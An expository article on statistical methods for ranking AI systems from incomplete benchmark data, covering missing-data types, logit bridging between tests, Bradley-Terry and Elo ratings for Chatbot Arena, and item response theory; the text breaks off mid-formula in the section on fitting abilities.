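# Statistical methods for ranking AI systems from incomplete evaluation data

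## What an incomplete set of test scores can show

Statistical ranking of AI systems means estimating which systems are stronger from incomplete test results. The results come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a system earns a score, usually the percentage it gets right. A ranking could start from simple averages if every system had been run on every benchmark, but nobody runs them all, and two systems that a buyer, a regulator or a researcher wants to compare have often never been run on the same one. Several statistical methods, some of them borrowed from chess and school examinations, estimate how the missing comparisons would have come out. Each method adds its own assumptions, so the ranking depends on those assumptions as well as the scores.

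Here, a system is an AI model in a stated configuration, including the tools it may use and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The evidence is usually laid out in a score grid, with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public store of evaluation results. By May 2026 it held about 200,000 results for 22,235 systems and 2,273 benchmarks. A complete grid would have about 50 million cells, so the store fills at most about 0.4% of it.

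Many of those systems and benchmarks are obscure, so few people need the missing scores. But smaller grids also have gaps. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined the part of the same store that keeps answers to individual questions, which covers 165 systems and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of its cells had a score, and 59% of all pairs of systems had no benchmark in common, so they could not be compared directly.

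### Why most cells are empty

Developers choose which results to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks highlighted in the announcements of 139 systems that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in a single release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. Announcements are advertising, and the study excluded the longer technical documents that often accompany them, so the full public record has somewhat fewer gaps than these figures suggest.

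Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between the top systems as scores rise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top systems score so close together, and so near the best result yet seen, that chance could account for the differences. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they compared the gap between the first and fifth systems with the error that comes from using a finite set of questions. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them. That count depends on their decision to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which they made to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the first system scores 92% and the fifth 90%, saturation on their scale from 0 to 1 is 0.93 with this discount and 0.09 without it. The discount has much less effect on the order of the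 benchmarks from most to least saturated than on the count.

Developers gain little from a score that several rivals match, so they move to newer and harder benchmarks. About 60% of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in 2025 announcements dated from 2024 or 2025. Few people run old systems on new tests, or new systems on tests on which they would score very high. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) examined a grid of 84 prominent systems and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled, and found that developers often report newer systems on different sets of benchmarks from older ones. The comparisons people most want, those across time, therefore rest on the fewest shared benchmarks.

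Evaluation is also expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run 9 systems once on 9 benchmarks, or roughly $500 per system on each benchmark. A single run of GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. Running everything eight times to measure how much results vary between attempts would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can cut the cost of simple question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold or more by running a well-chosen sample of the questions. On benchmarks where a system works through a long task, the savings so far are between twofold and 3.5-fold.

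The available scores seldom have a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that 98.2% of 49,865 system–benchmark pairs have results from only one party. The party that publishes a score therefore usually decides alone whether it appears in the data and what value is recorded.

### Three kinds of missing data

A missing score is misleading when the reason it is missing is related to what the score would have been. Statisticians distinguish three cases of missing data.

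Scores are missing completely at random when every cell has the same chance of being empty, whatever the system, the benchmark or the score. This can happen when a server fails or a file is lost. The remaining scores are then a random sample of the whole grid.

Scores are "missing at random" when the chance that a score is missing depends only on information the analyst has. An old system may lack a score on a new benchmark because of its release date. The benchmark's scores then come mostly from strong systems, so they aren't a fair sample. But among systems with the same release date and the same known scores, whether a score is missing gives no further information about what it would be. A method that properly uses the release dates and known scores can therefore correct for the imbalance.

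Scores are missing not at random when the chance that a score is missing depends on its unseen value, even after accounting for all the observed data. For example, a developer may run a benchmark, dislike the result and leave it out. The published scores are then too high on average, and we can't tell from them by how much.

The same event can cause different kinds of gaps. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three kinds in grids where each column is a single question, and it gives a system's refusal to answer on safety grounds as a cause of both completely random gaps and gaps that are not random. Both classifications are reasonable, because a filter triggered by harmless wording removes answers more or less at random, while one triggered by dangerous chemistry may remove exactly the questions on which the system differs most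 from the other systems.

Checking the observed data can reveal whether gaps are linked to known facts about the systems, but not whether they are linked to the missing scores themselves. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that 181 of 4,576 systems on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results, lacked some results. The gaps showed no relation to a system's size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns dropped those systems, which was sensible because they made up only 4% of the rows. Deletion does not work on a sparse grid. In the one that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, the largest group of systems with complete results on 13 benchmarks has six members.

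*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns against treating a missing score as a bad result, because the public record does not show whether a system lacks an ability or whether nobody has measured or reported it.

### Four systems and two tests

Ranking systems can require much more than their test scores. For example, systems A and B might have taken Test 1, while systems C and D took Test 2.

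| System | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | |
| B | 60% | |
| C | | 70% |
| D | | 50% |

If system A did better than system B on one test, and system C did better than system D on another, we can compare A with C only if we know how much harder one test is than the other.

Percentages are awkward for that purpose because they stop at 0 and 100. A test cannot be "20 points harder" for a system that scores only 10% on the easier one. Most methods therefore convert a score p (written as a fraction) into its logit, the logarithm of the odds:

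logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has even odds and a logit of 0. A score of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39, and 20% has a logit of −1.39. Logits have no upper limit, and the same difference in scores is a larger difference in logits near 0% or 100%. Going from 90% to 95% increases the logit by 0.75, nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%.

Now suppose that a system's logit on a test equals the system's ability minus the test's difficulty. The table gives

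ability of A − difficulty of Test 1 = 1.39

ability of C − difficulty of Test 2 = 0.85

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

ability of C − ability of A = (difficulty of Test 2 − difficulty of Test 1) − 0.54

If the tests are equally hard, A leads by 0.54. If Test 2 is 0.54 harder, the two systems tie, and if it is a full unit harder, C leads by 0.46. All three cases fit the four scores exactly. Adding ten thousand questions to each test would make the four scores more precise but would not show how much the tests differ in difficulty. Statisticians say that the order of A and C is not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it.

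Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a milder version of the problem in a grid whose parts are connected. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero and measure everything from there. This is harmless because it preserves the differences between systems. In the four-system grid, adding the same amount to A, B and Test 1 but not to C, D and Test 2 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, but it can change which systems rank higher.

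An assumption can replace the missing link. If we assume the tests are equally hard, A is ahead by 0.54. If we instead assume that A and B are on average as strong as C and D, test 2 is harder by 0.47 and A's lead shrinks to 0.07. The second assumption would be reasonable if someone had assigned systems to tests at random. With real benchmarks, the newer test usually goes to newer and stronger systems, so this assumption would overrate the older ones.

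### Adding a bridge

Let B now take Test 2 as well, and score 40%. B has become a bridge, a system tested on two benchmarks, so that the two sides of the grid can be compared. (A benchmark that two groups of systems have both taken does the same job.) B's logit is 0.41 on Test 1 and −0.41 on Test 2, and before rounding the difference is 0.81. If B itself is the same on both occasions, Test 2 is 0.81 harder, and

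ability of C − ability of A = 0.81 − 0.54 = 0.27

Translated back, C would score about 84% on Test 1, against A's 80%. C had the lower percentage and comes out ahead.

How firm is that lead? Each score rests on a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so A's 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. On the logit scale the formula becomes 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). The comparison of C with A uses four scores, and when errors are independent their squares add up:

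| Score | Standard error in logits | Its square |
|---|---|---|
| A on Test 1, 80% | 0.250 | 0.0625 |
| B on Test 1, 60% | 0.204 | 0.0417 |
| B on Test 2, 40% | 0.204 | 0.0417 |
| C on Test 2, 70% | 0.218 | 0.0476 |
| Sum | | 0.1935 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.1935, or 0.44, which is larger than the lead of 0.27. A and B answered the same questions, as did B and C, so their errors partly cancel and the true standard error is probably somewhat smaller. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.59 to 1.13. It includes a clear lead for A, a tie and a large lead for C. With these scores, each test would need about 1,000 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

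A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A 95% credible interval, which Bayesian methods produce, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a prior, which describes what seemed plausible before the data came in. The two can look alike on a chart. Coverage is the share of intervals, of either kind, that actually contain the true value. If only 80 in 100 intervals with a 95% label do so, the label overstates how certain the estimates are.

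Nearly half of the summed error, 0.083 out of 0.1935, comes from B, which is not one of the systems being compared. Longer chains increase the error. Suppose A and C are at opposite ends of a row of tests, and each neighbouring pair of tests shares one bridge system with scores of 60% and 40%. Each additional link adds 0.083 to the sum, so the standard error grows from 0.44 with one link to 0.53 with two, 0.60 with three and 0.97 with ten. Using more bridges between the same two tests reduces the error. Ten systems like B, each tested on both Test 1 and Test 2, would lower the standard error to 0.34, close to the 0.33 that the scores of A and C contribute on their own. This is why Ho and colleagues removed systems with results on three benchmarks or fewer before fitting their scale.

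Saturated benchmarks are poor bridges for the same reason. A system that scores 98% on 100 questions has a standard error of 0.71 in logits, more than three times B's. At 100%, the logit is infinite and the simple formula no longer works.

### What the bridge takes for granted

The calculation assumes that B's strength relative to the other systems is the same on both tests. If Test 1 covers mathematics, Test 2 covers programming, and B is worse at programming than its general level suggests, then B's 40% makes Test 2 look harder than it is, and the estimate of C's ability is too high. If B had scored 47%, A and C would have tied. Statisticians call this kind of change in relative strength between tests a system-by-benchmark interaction, and the standard error of 0.44 does not account for it.

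C's estimated lead over A also depends on the choice of scale. In percentage points, B's score fell by 20 from Test 1 to Test 2, so C's 70% on Test 2 corresponds to 90% on Test 1, which puts C 10 points ahead of A. In logits, the lead is 4 points. If we use error rates instead, B's rose by half, from 40% to 60%, so C's 30% on Test 2 corresponds to 20% on Test 1, the same as A's, and C has no lead. Each calculation fits the grid perfectly because it has five unknowns (four abilities and one difference in difficulty) and there are only five scores, so we can't use the scores to choose between them. Checking the assumption takes more than the minimum overlap between the tests. For instance, the logit calculation predicts that A would score 64% on Test 2, so a result of 45% would suggest that something is wrong with the link through B.

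B must also be the same system under the same conditions. Batzner and colleagues recall that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has published scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that poses the questions and marks the answers. The two scores are 0.61 logits apart, more than twice C's lead over A. Such mismatches are hard to rule out from the public record, since 98% of the rows in Batzner and colleagues' store don't name the service or software that ran the model.

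By reporting scores selectively, the developer of the bridge system, B, can also change how two other companies' systems, A and C, compare, probably without meaning to. If B's developer tries several configurations on Test 2 and publishes the best score, 45%, instead of a typical 40%, Test 2 looks easier and C's lead over A falls from 0.27 to 0.07.

### Where the methods part

Methods for ranking from incomplete scores differ in whether they assume a single scale of capability. Ho and colleagues give each system one number. They concede that one number cannot cleanly capture capability, but defend the choice as the simplest thing to try. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two underlying factors to predict missing scores. If systems differ mainly in what they are good at, the order of A and C depends on the mix of tasks, and some critics conclude that nobody should publish an overall order.

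The methods also differ in how they treat missing scores. Most assume that, given the observed scores, which ones are missing is random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their data are too concentrated in popular systems and benchmarks for the usual mathematical guarantees to apply. They test their predictions by hiding some of the known scores, but all of these were published. Scores that developers chose not to publish may be harder to predict, and this test cannot show whether they are.

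The 95% intervals in two rankings of the same systems can account for different sources of uncertainty. A narrow error bar may reflect only the number of questions or votes, as the 0.44 does. A wider one may also account for the uneven strengths of the bridge systems, changes of harness, or which benchmarks the grid happens to include.

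## Ranking from head-to-head comparisons with Elo and Bradley-Terry

When two systems answer the same question, its difficulty affects both. A judge who picks the better answer can therefore compare them without knowing the question's difficulty, which was missing from the four-system grid. We can estimate a rating of each system's strength from many such verdicts across different pairs. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for this in 1952. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised a rule for updating chess ratings after each game. The modern form of his rule uses the same formula.

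### The case for comparing answers

Pairwise rating works without a shared test as long as a chain of compared pairs links every system to every other. Fifty systems make 1,225 possible pairs, but comparing 49 well-chosen pairs is enough to link them all.

Head-to-head comparison also suits requests that have no single right answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that fixed tests miss the open-ended way people use chat systems, and that test questions can leak into training data. Visitors to their website type any request, read answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the answer they prefer. Visitors don't have to agree on a grading scale, and their votes directly measure what users like.

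Gaps in the votes are less suspicious than gaps in a score grid. The website picks each pair before anyone sees the answers, so a developer can't look at one bad result and withhold it. If the website chooses pairs based on earlier votes, those votes are in the data, so the unseen comparisons are missing at random. This advantage is weaker when developers privately test several versions or the website shows some systems far more often than others.

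The votes are noisy, but they mostly match expert judgments. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check facts and judge a sample of battles, the website's term for comparisons. Users agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They also warn that the users are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that the votes measure helpfulness, not safety.

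An overall rating also depends on which requests visitors happen to make, because it is an average over them. When another AI system judged the responses, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of a sample of requests to program games in Python, but on only 53% of requests about films.

### From odds to ratings

Suppose that A beats B with odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1. Bradley and Terry's model assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 2, or 82% of the time, even if they have never met. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each system can have a rating β such that

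logit(P(A beats B)) = β_A − β_B

Solving for the probability gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

This is the same logit calculation as in the four-system grid, except that an opponent replaces the test. Again, only the differences between ratings matter, so analysts set one rating, or the average, to zero.

To estimate the ratings, let w_ij be the number of times system i beat system j. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results given the ratings. If the battles are independent, it is the product of P(i beats j) raised to the power w_ij over all pairs, in both directions. Its logarithm is

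ln L = Σ w_ij · ln P(i beats j)

The best-fitting ratings maximize this sum. The slope of the sum with respect to one system's rating is that system's actual number of wins minus the number predicted from the ratings. At the maximum every slope is zero, so each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Standard software can estimate the ratings by logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which covers systems that interpret images, describes a setup with one row of data per battle. Each row holds +1 for the system shown first, −1 for the system shown second and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the first system won, and the regression coefficients are the ratings.

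If A beats B in 60 of 100 battles and B beats C in 75 of 100, A leads B by 0.41 and B leads C by 1.10, so A leads C by 1.50. The standard error of A's lead over C is 0.31, by the same formula as for test scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 2.11, so A would beat C between 71% and 89% of the time.

Most leaderboards convert these ratings to the scale used in chess, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. One logit is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, so A's lead over C is 261 points. A 100-point lead gives odds of 10^(100/400), or 1.78 to 1, which is a win rate of 64%, while a 10-point lead gives a win rate of only 51.4%.

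### Why the order of games matters in Elo

Elo's rule needs no large calculation. Before each game, the current ratings R give A an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, A's actual score S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and

new R_A = R_A + K(S − E)

B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The operator chooses K, which sets how far one game can move a rating.

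Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. If systems A and B both start at 1000 with K = 32 and A wins the first game, their ratings become 1016 and 984. A's expected score is now 0.546, so when B wins the second game, A loses 17.5 points. The final ratings are about 998.5 for A and 1001.5 for B. If B had won first and A second, A would be ahead. Bradley-Terry gives a tie in both cases because it uses only the win totals, and each system has one win.

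Elo's rule takes one small step towards the Bradley-Terry fit after each game, because S − E is the slope of that game's log-likelihood. The steps don't shrink as games accumulate, so the ratings never settle on that fit. If two equally strong systems kept playing each other at K = 32, the gap between their ratings would keep fluctuating, with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but makes the ratings slower to correct. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that the step-by-step ratings do not converge to the true values, whereas a fit to all the data at once does, if true values exist.

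Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a fixed version of an AI system, whose strength stays the same. LMSYS, the research group that ran the *Chatbot Arena* website, announced in December 2023 that it had replaced Elo's rule with Bradley-Terry, which made the ratings much more stable. By then it had over 130,000 votes. It also began listing dated versions of commercial systems separately, such as two versions of GPT-4, which makes the assumption of constant strength more realistic. Many people still call the results "Elo scores" because the scale is the same.

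### When there is no finite rating

Bradley-Terry gives a finite and unique set of ratings only if, however we divide the systems into two groups, each group contains a system that has beaten one in the other group. This condition is stricter than requiring that comparisons connect all the systems, directly or indirectly.

If two groups of systems have never been compared with each other, the data do not identify the gap between them. If they have been compared but one group won every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Suppose a new system wins all five of its battles against one opponent. A lead of 1 logit gives that result a probability of 21%, a lead of 3 gives 78% and a lead of 5 gives 97%, and the probability keeps rising as the lead grows.

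Software rarely reports an infinite rating, either because it stops at a large number that depends on its settings or because the analyst has added a penalty that pulls all ratings towards zero. The penalty guarantees finite ratings, but an unbeaten system's rating depends heavily on the penalty's strength. When two groups have never met, the usual penalty on squared ratings gives both groups the same average rating. This is the assumption of equal strength that would have misled us in the four-system grid.

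### Ties, length and style

The Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties, though Chatbot Arena's visitors can choose "tie" or "both are bad". Suppose model A wins 30 of 100 battles against model B, B wins 10 and 60 are ties. If the analyst drops the ties, A has won 75% of the remaining battles and leads by 191 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A has 60% of the wins and leads by 70 points.

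A third option is to add ties to the statistical model. In an extension that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, A wins only if it clears a margin η:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B − η))

The formula for B is the same with the ratings swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The model fits these 100 battles exactly when η = 1.52 and A leads by 117 points. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) proposes an extended model of this kind for Chatbot Arena, since ties are a notable share of human judgements. All three leads come from the same votes, so a gap in points means little unless readers know how the leaderboard treats ties.

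Users may also vote for an answer because it is longer or better formatted. To adjust for this, analysts add terms to the regression:

logit(P(A beats B)) = β_A − β_B + γ·z

Here z is the standardized difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and the regression estimates γ along with the ratings. In Chou and colleagues' 30,000 battles, γ for length was 0.27 overall, so one unit of extra length would turn an even contest into a 57% win rate. It was 0.46 for requests to describe an image and 0.20 for programming. Chou and colleagues attribute much of the high rating of InternVL2, the best open system in their data, to its style.

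The adjusted ratings estimate which system users would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. This stops a developer from raising its system's rating by padding answers. But longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user wanted, and the regression can't separate useful detail from padding, so the adjustment may also remove some credit for real quality. I would not treat either the adjusted or the unadjusted ratings as the correct ones.

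### How Chatbot Arena worked in 2024

By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 systems. Its designers chose each pair of systems with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. If the votes on two pairs are equally variable, a pair with 25 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 100. In a simulation based on the real ratings, this rule needed 35% fewer votes than random pairing to estimate pairwise win rates to a given precision, but only 5% fewer to estimate the ratings themselves.

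The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If that assumption fails, as it may, the ratings can depend on how often each pair was compared. Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each battle by one over the probability of choosing that pair, so that every pair had the same expected influence.

They tried two ways to compute confidence intervals. The bootstrap draws a new set of battles at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. After many rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the ratings might have varied. The sandwich method needs only one fit. It combines the curvature H of the function that the fit minimises, which shows how tightly the data hold the ratings in place, with the actual variability G of the battles' contributions to its slope:

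variance of the ratings ≈ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

The name comes from G's place between the two copies of H⁻¹. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the battles have equal weights, G equals H and the formula reduces to the ordinary H⁻¹. If the model is wrong, the interval still describes the uncertainty in the best-fitting ratings, but those ratings may poorly predict the results between individual pairs.

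The two methods gave nearly identical intervals, with about the right coverage in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true. The paper used the sandwich intervals because they were smaller in large samples. However, the public leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena, formerly LMArena, is the company that grew out of the project.

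### Turning intervals into ranks

In the 2024 design, a system's rank was one plus the number of systems whose whole interval lay above its own, so several systems could share a rank. Arena now gives each system a unique "raw rank", based on its rating alone, and a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread follows the 2024 rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other systems whose intervals extend above the lower end of this system's interval.

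LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source release of the ranking code, includes a sample top ten. Applying both rules to it gives the following for the first five systems, with the spreads counting only those ten:

| System | Rating | 95% interval | 2024 rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 | 2 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
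| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| GPT-4o, March version | 1078 | 1071 to 1085 | 2 | 5 | 2 to 9 |

The raw ranks put the last four systems in an order that the votes barely support. But two systems can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. The March preview of Gemini leads o3 by 18.5 points, and their intervals overlap. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 8.8, so the lead is 2.1 standard errors, enough to exclude zero at the 95% level.

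Making many comparisons creates the opposite problem, because a few of dozens of separate 95% intervals will probably miss the true value. The 2024 paper guarantees with 95% confidence that no system is ranked too low, which requires wider intervals that contain all the true ratings at once. Chiang and colleagues published both the separate and the wider intervals.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a system joins the leaderboard. A system with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings has a rating interval of about 21 points either way. In the sample top ten, only 18 points separate fourth place from tenth.

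The website now usually picks public systems with equal probability, but it shows new and leading ones more often. The policy's claim that weighting keeps the ratings unbiased under any sampling probabilities is too strong, because weights can't supply battles that never took place. A retired system is never compared with one released after its retirement, and two unreleased systems are never compared with each other, because the policy requires a public system in every battle. For those pairs, the ratings still depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Stronger weighting, which Arena introduced in July 2025, also widened the intervals and produced more ties between systems.

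Arena has also changed what goes into the regression. In August 2025 it stopped adjusting for style by default on its web search leaderboard because it had noticed that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-system chats that it had converted into battles partway through. In these battles, users favoured the answer on the left, and systems had an advantage if the same company had made the system that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Arena's *FAQ* says that one reason for using Bradley-Terry is that such terms are easy to add. It also says that Arena counts only votes cast before the user learns the systems' names.

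Arena's leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, opened in June 2026 and doesn't rely on votes alone. It uses signs such as whether users download the files, try again or express disapproval.

### SWE-Duel and its 50 matches

Head-to-head ratings can be based on software tests instead of human judgments. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun et al., 2026) had coding systems set problems for each other. One system adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the code without knowing there is a bug, and wins the turn only if its revised version passes every test, including hidden ones. Eleven competitors, each a language model with a particular harness, played 50 matches of 30 turns. A drawn match counted as half a win for each side. Ten competitors all played each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later and played only five of them, which cost $243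 instead of an estimated $379 for all ten.

GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness came first, rated 2.82 logits above the average. Its 95% interval ran from 1.30 to 9.48, and its rank could have been from first to fifth. No two adjacent systems in the ranking could be distinguished at the 95% level, though the intervals separated the leaders from the bottom few.

The upper limit of 9.48 would mean odds of about 13,000 to 1 against an average competitor, which ten matches are too few to establish. The likely cause is that many bootstrap samples don't meet the condition for finite ratings. The published totals of wins, draws and losses imply that the top seven competitors met the bottom four in 23 matches, won 22 and drew one. Without that draw, the best-fitting gap between the two groups would be infinite. The intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the 50 matches, and each sample has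 a 36% chance of leaving out any given match. More than a third of the refits therefore probably had no finite solution, and the extreme ends of the intervals depend on how the software handled them.

The ranking also depends on what counts as one comparison. If each match is one comparison, a match won by 16 turns to 14 has the same weight as one won by 30 to 0. When Minn and colleagues fitted the model to the 1,500 turns instead of the matches, GPT-5.5 with Codex fell to fourth and Claude Opus 4.8 with the mini-swe-agent harness moved from second to first. In 281 turns, one side failed to produce a valid problem and the other won automatically. Without those turns, Nemotron 3 Ultra rose from ninth in the match ranking to third, but nine of its ten remaining wins as a problem-setter came from the same bug. The intervals for most competitors also overlapped in this refit.

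### When preferences go round in a circle

Bradley-Terry can't represent intransitive preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. They can arise even if every user is consistent, because different users want different things.

If each of these wins happens 70% of the time and each pair has the same number of battles, the best-fitting ratings are equal. The model therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. More votes narrow the confidence intervals but don't reduce that error.

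If A and B meet 800 times while the other two pairs meet 100 times each, the unweighted fit puts A 59 points above C and C 59 points above B. This order comes entirely from how often each pair meets, and it places A above C even though C beats A 70% of the time. Weighting the pairs equally restores the three-way tie.

Chiang and colleagues offer a "nonparametric" alternative, which drops the assumption that odds multiply. It starts from the separate win rate of every pair. They choose one system r as a reference and consider every route to system m that passes through all the other systems. They add up the log odds along each route and average the totals. Most of the steps cancel out, because for each one there is an equally common step in the opposite direction, and what remains is

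score of m = average over every other system k of [logit P(k beats r) + logit P(m beats k)]

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, each bracket equals β_m − β_r and the scores match the usual ratings. The scores are still well defined if the model fails, and their confidence intervals remain valid in large samples.

Even with a valid interval, the score may not be a sensible basis for ranking. In the symmetrical circle with A as the reference, B scores 0.42, the average of −0.85 from its direct comparison with A and 1.69 from the route through C. By the same calculation C scores −0.42, while A, as the reference, scores 0. This ranks the systems B, A, C, with 74 points between neighbours, although nothing in the preferences favours any of them. With B as the reference, the order becomes C, B, A. Averaging each system's log odds against all its opponents is simpler and would correctly give a tie.

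Both of these scores also need a win rate strictly between 0% and 100% for every pair, so neither can rank two systems that have never been compared directly. For 50 systems, they need votes on all 1,225 pairs instead of as few as 49.

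## Placing systems and benchmarks on one ability scale

Head-to-head ratings require new comparisons, in which someone runs the systems and judges their answers. Developers and testers have already published thousands of benchmark scores, and some researchers argue that these overlap enough to put all the systems and benchmarks on one scale. The best-known attempt is by Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

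### Students who sat different exams

Item response theory begins with single questions, or "items". In its two-parameter version, the chance that a student answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability. The two parameters belong to the question: b is its difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and a is its slope. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If the slope is 1, a student one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a student one unit below it has a 27% chance. If the slope is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the answer is better evidence of which student is stronger. When every slope is 1, the formula is the same as the logit calculation for the four-system grid.

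Examiners can compare two exams by putting some of the same questions in both. If this year's students do better on the shared questions than last year's did, this year's students are stronger, and the examiners can allow for that when they estimate how hard the other questions were. A student's expected mark on an exam is the sum of their chances of answering each question correctly. If students of the same ability would be expected to score 31 on last year's exam and 28 on this year's, the examiners treat those marks as equivalent. If the shared questions leak, this year's students will look stronger than they are, and the comparison will be wrong.

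### From questions to whole benchmarks

For many benchmarks, the public record has only each system's overall percentage. Ho and colleagues therefore apply the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the system's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability at which a system would score 50%. Because the study used overall scores, it could include more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier studies that needed each system's answer to every question.

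The benchmark's slope α now depends largely on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose every question has a slope of 2. If all the questions are equally hard, one extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 88%. If their difficulties are spread evenly from three units below the average to three units above it, the same increase raises the score only to 67%. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes how a wide spread covers more levels of ability but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

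Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the group's public index, which uses a different unit. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a system needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

If we know a benchmark's difficulty and slope, we can convert a score into an ability:

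C = D + logit(score) / α

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ability of 149.9, and a score of 49% on WeirdML corresponds to 144.9. If one system gets both scores, an ability of 149.1 minimizes the total squared error in its predicted scores. This estimate is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because a given change in ability changes the predicted ARC-AGI score more than twice as much as the predicted WeirdML score.

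### Fitting everything at once

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the fit has to estimate them together with the abilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the grid. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but the other scores came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different systems.

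The fit looks for the values that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. It minimizes a quantity called the loss, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives in full:

loss = Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) · [Σ (α² + D²) + Σ C²]

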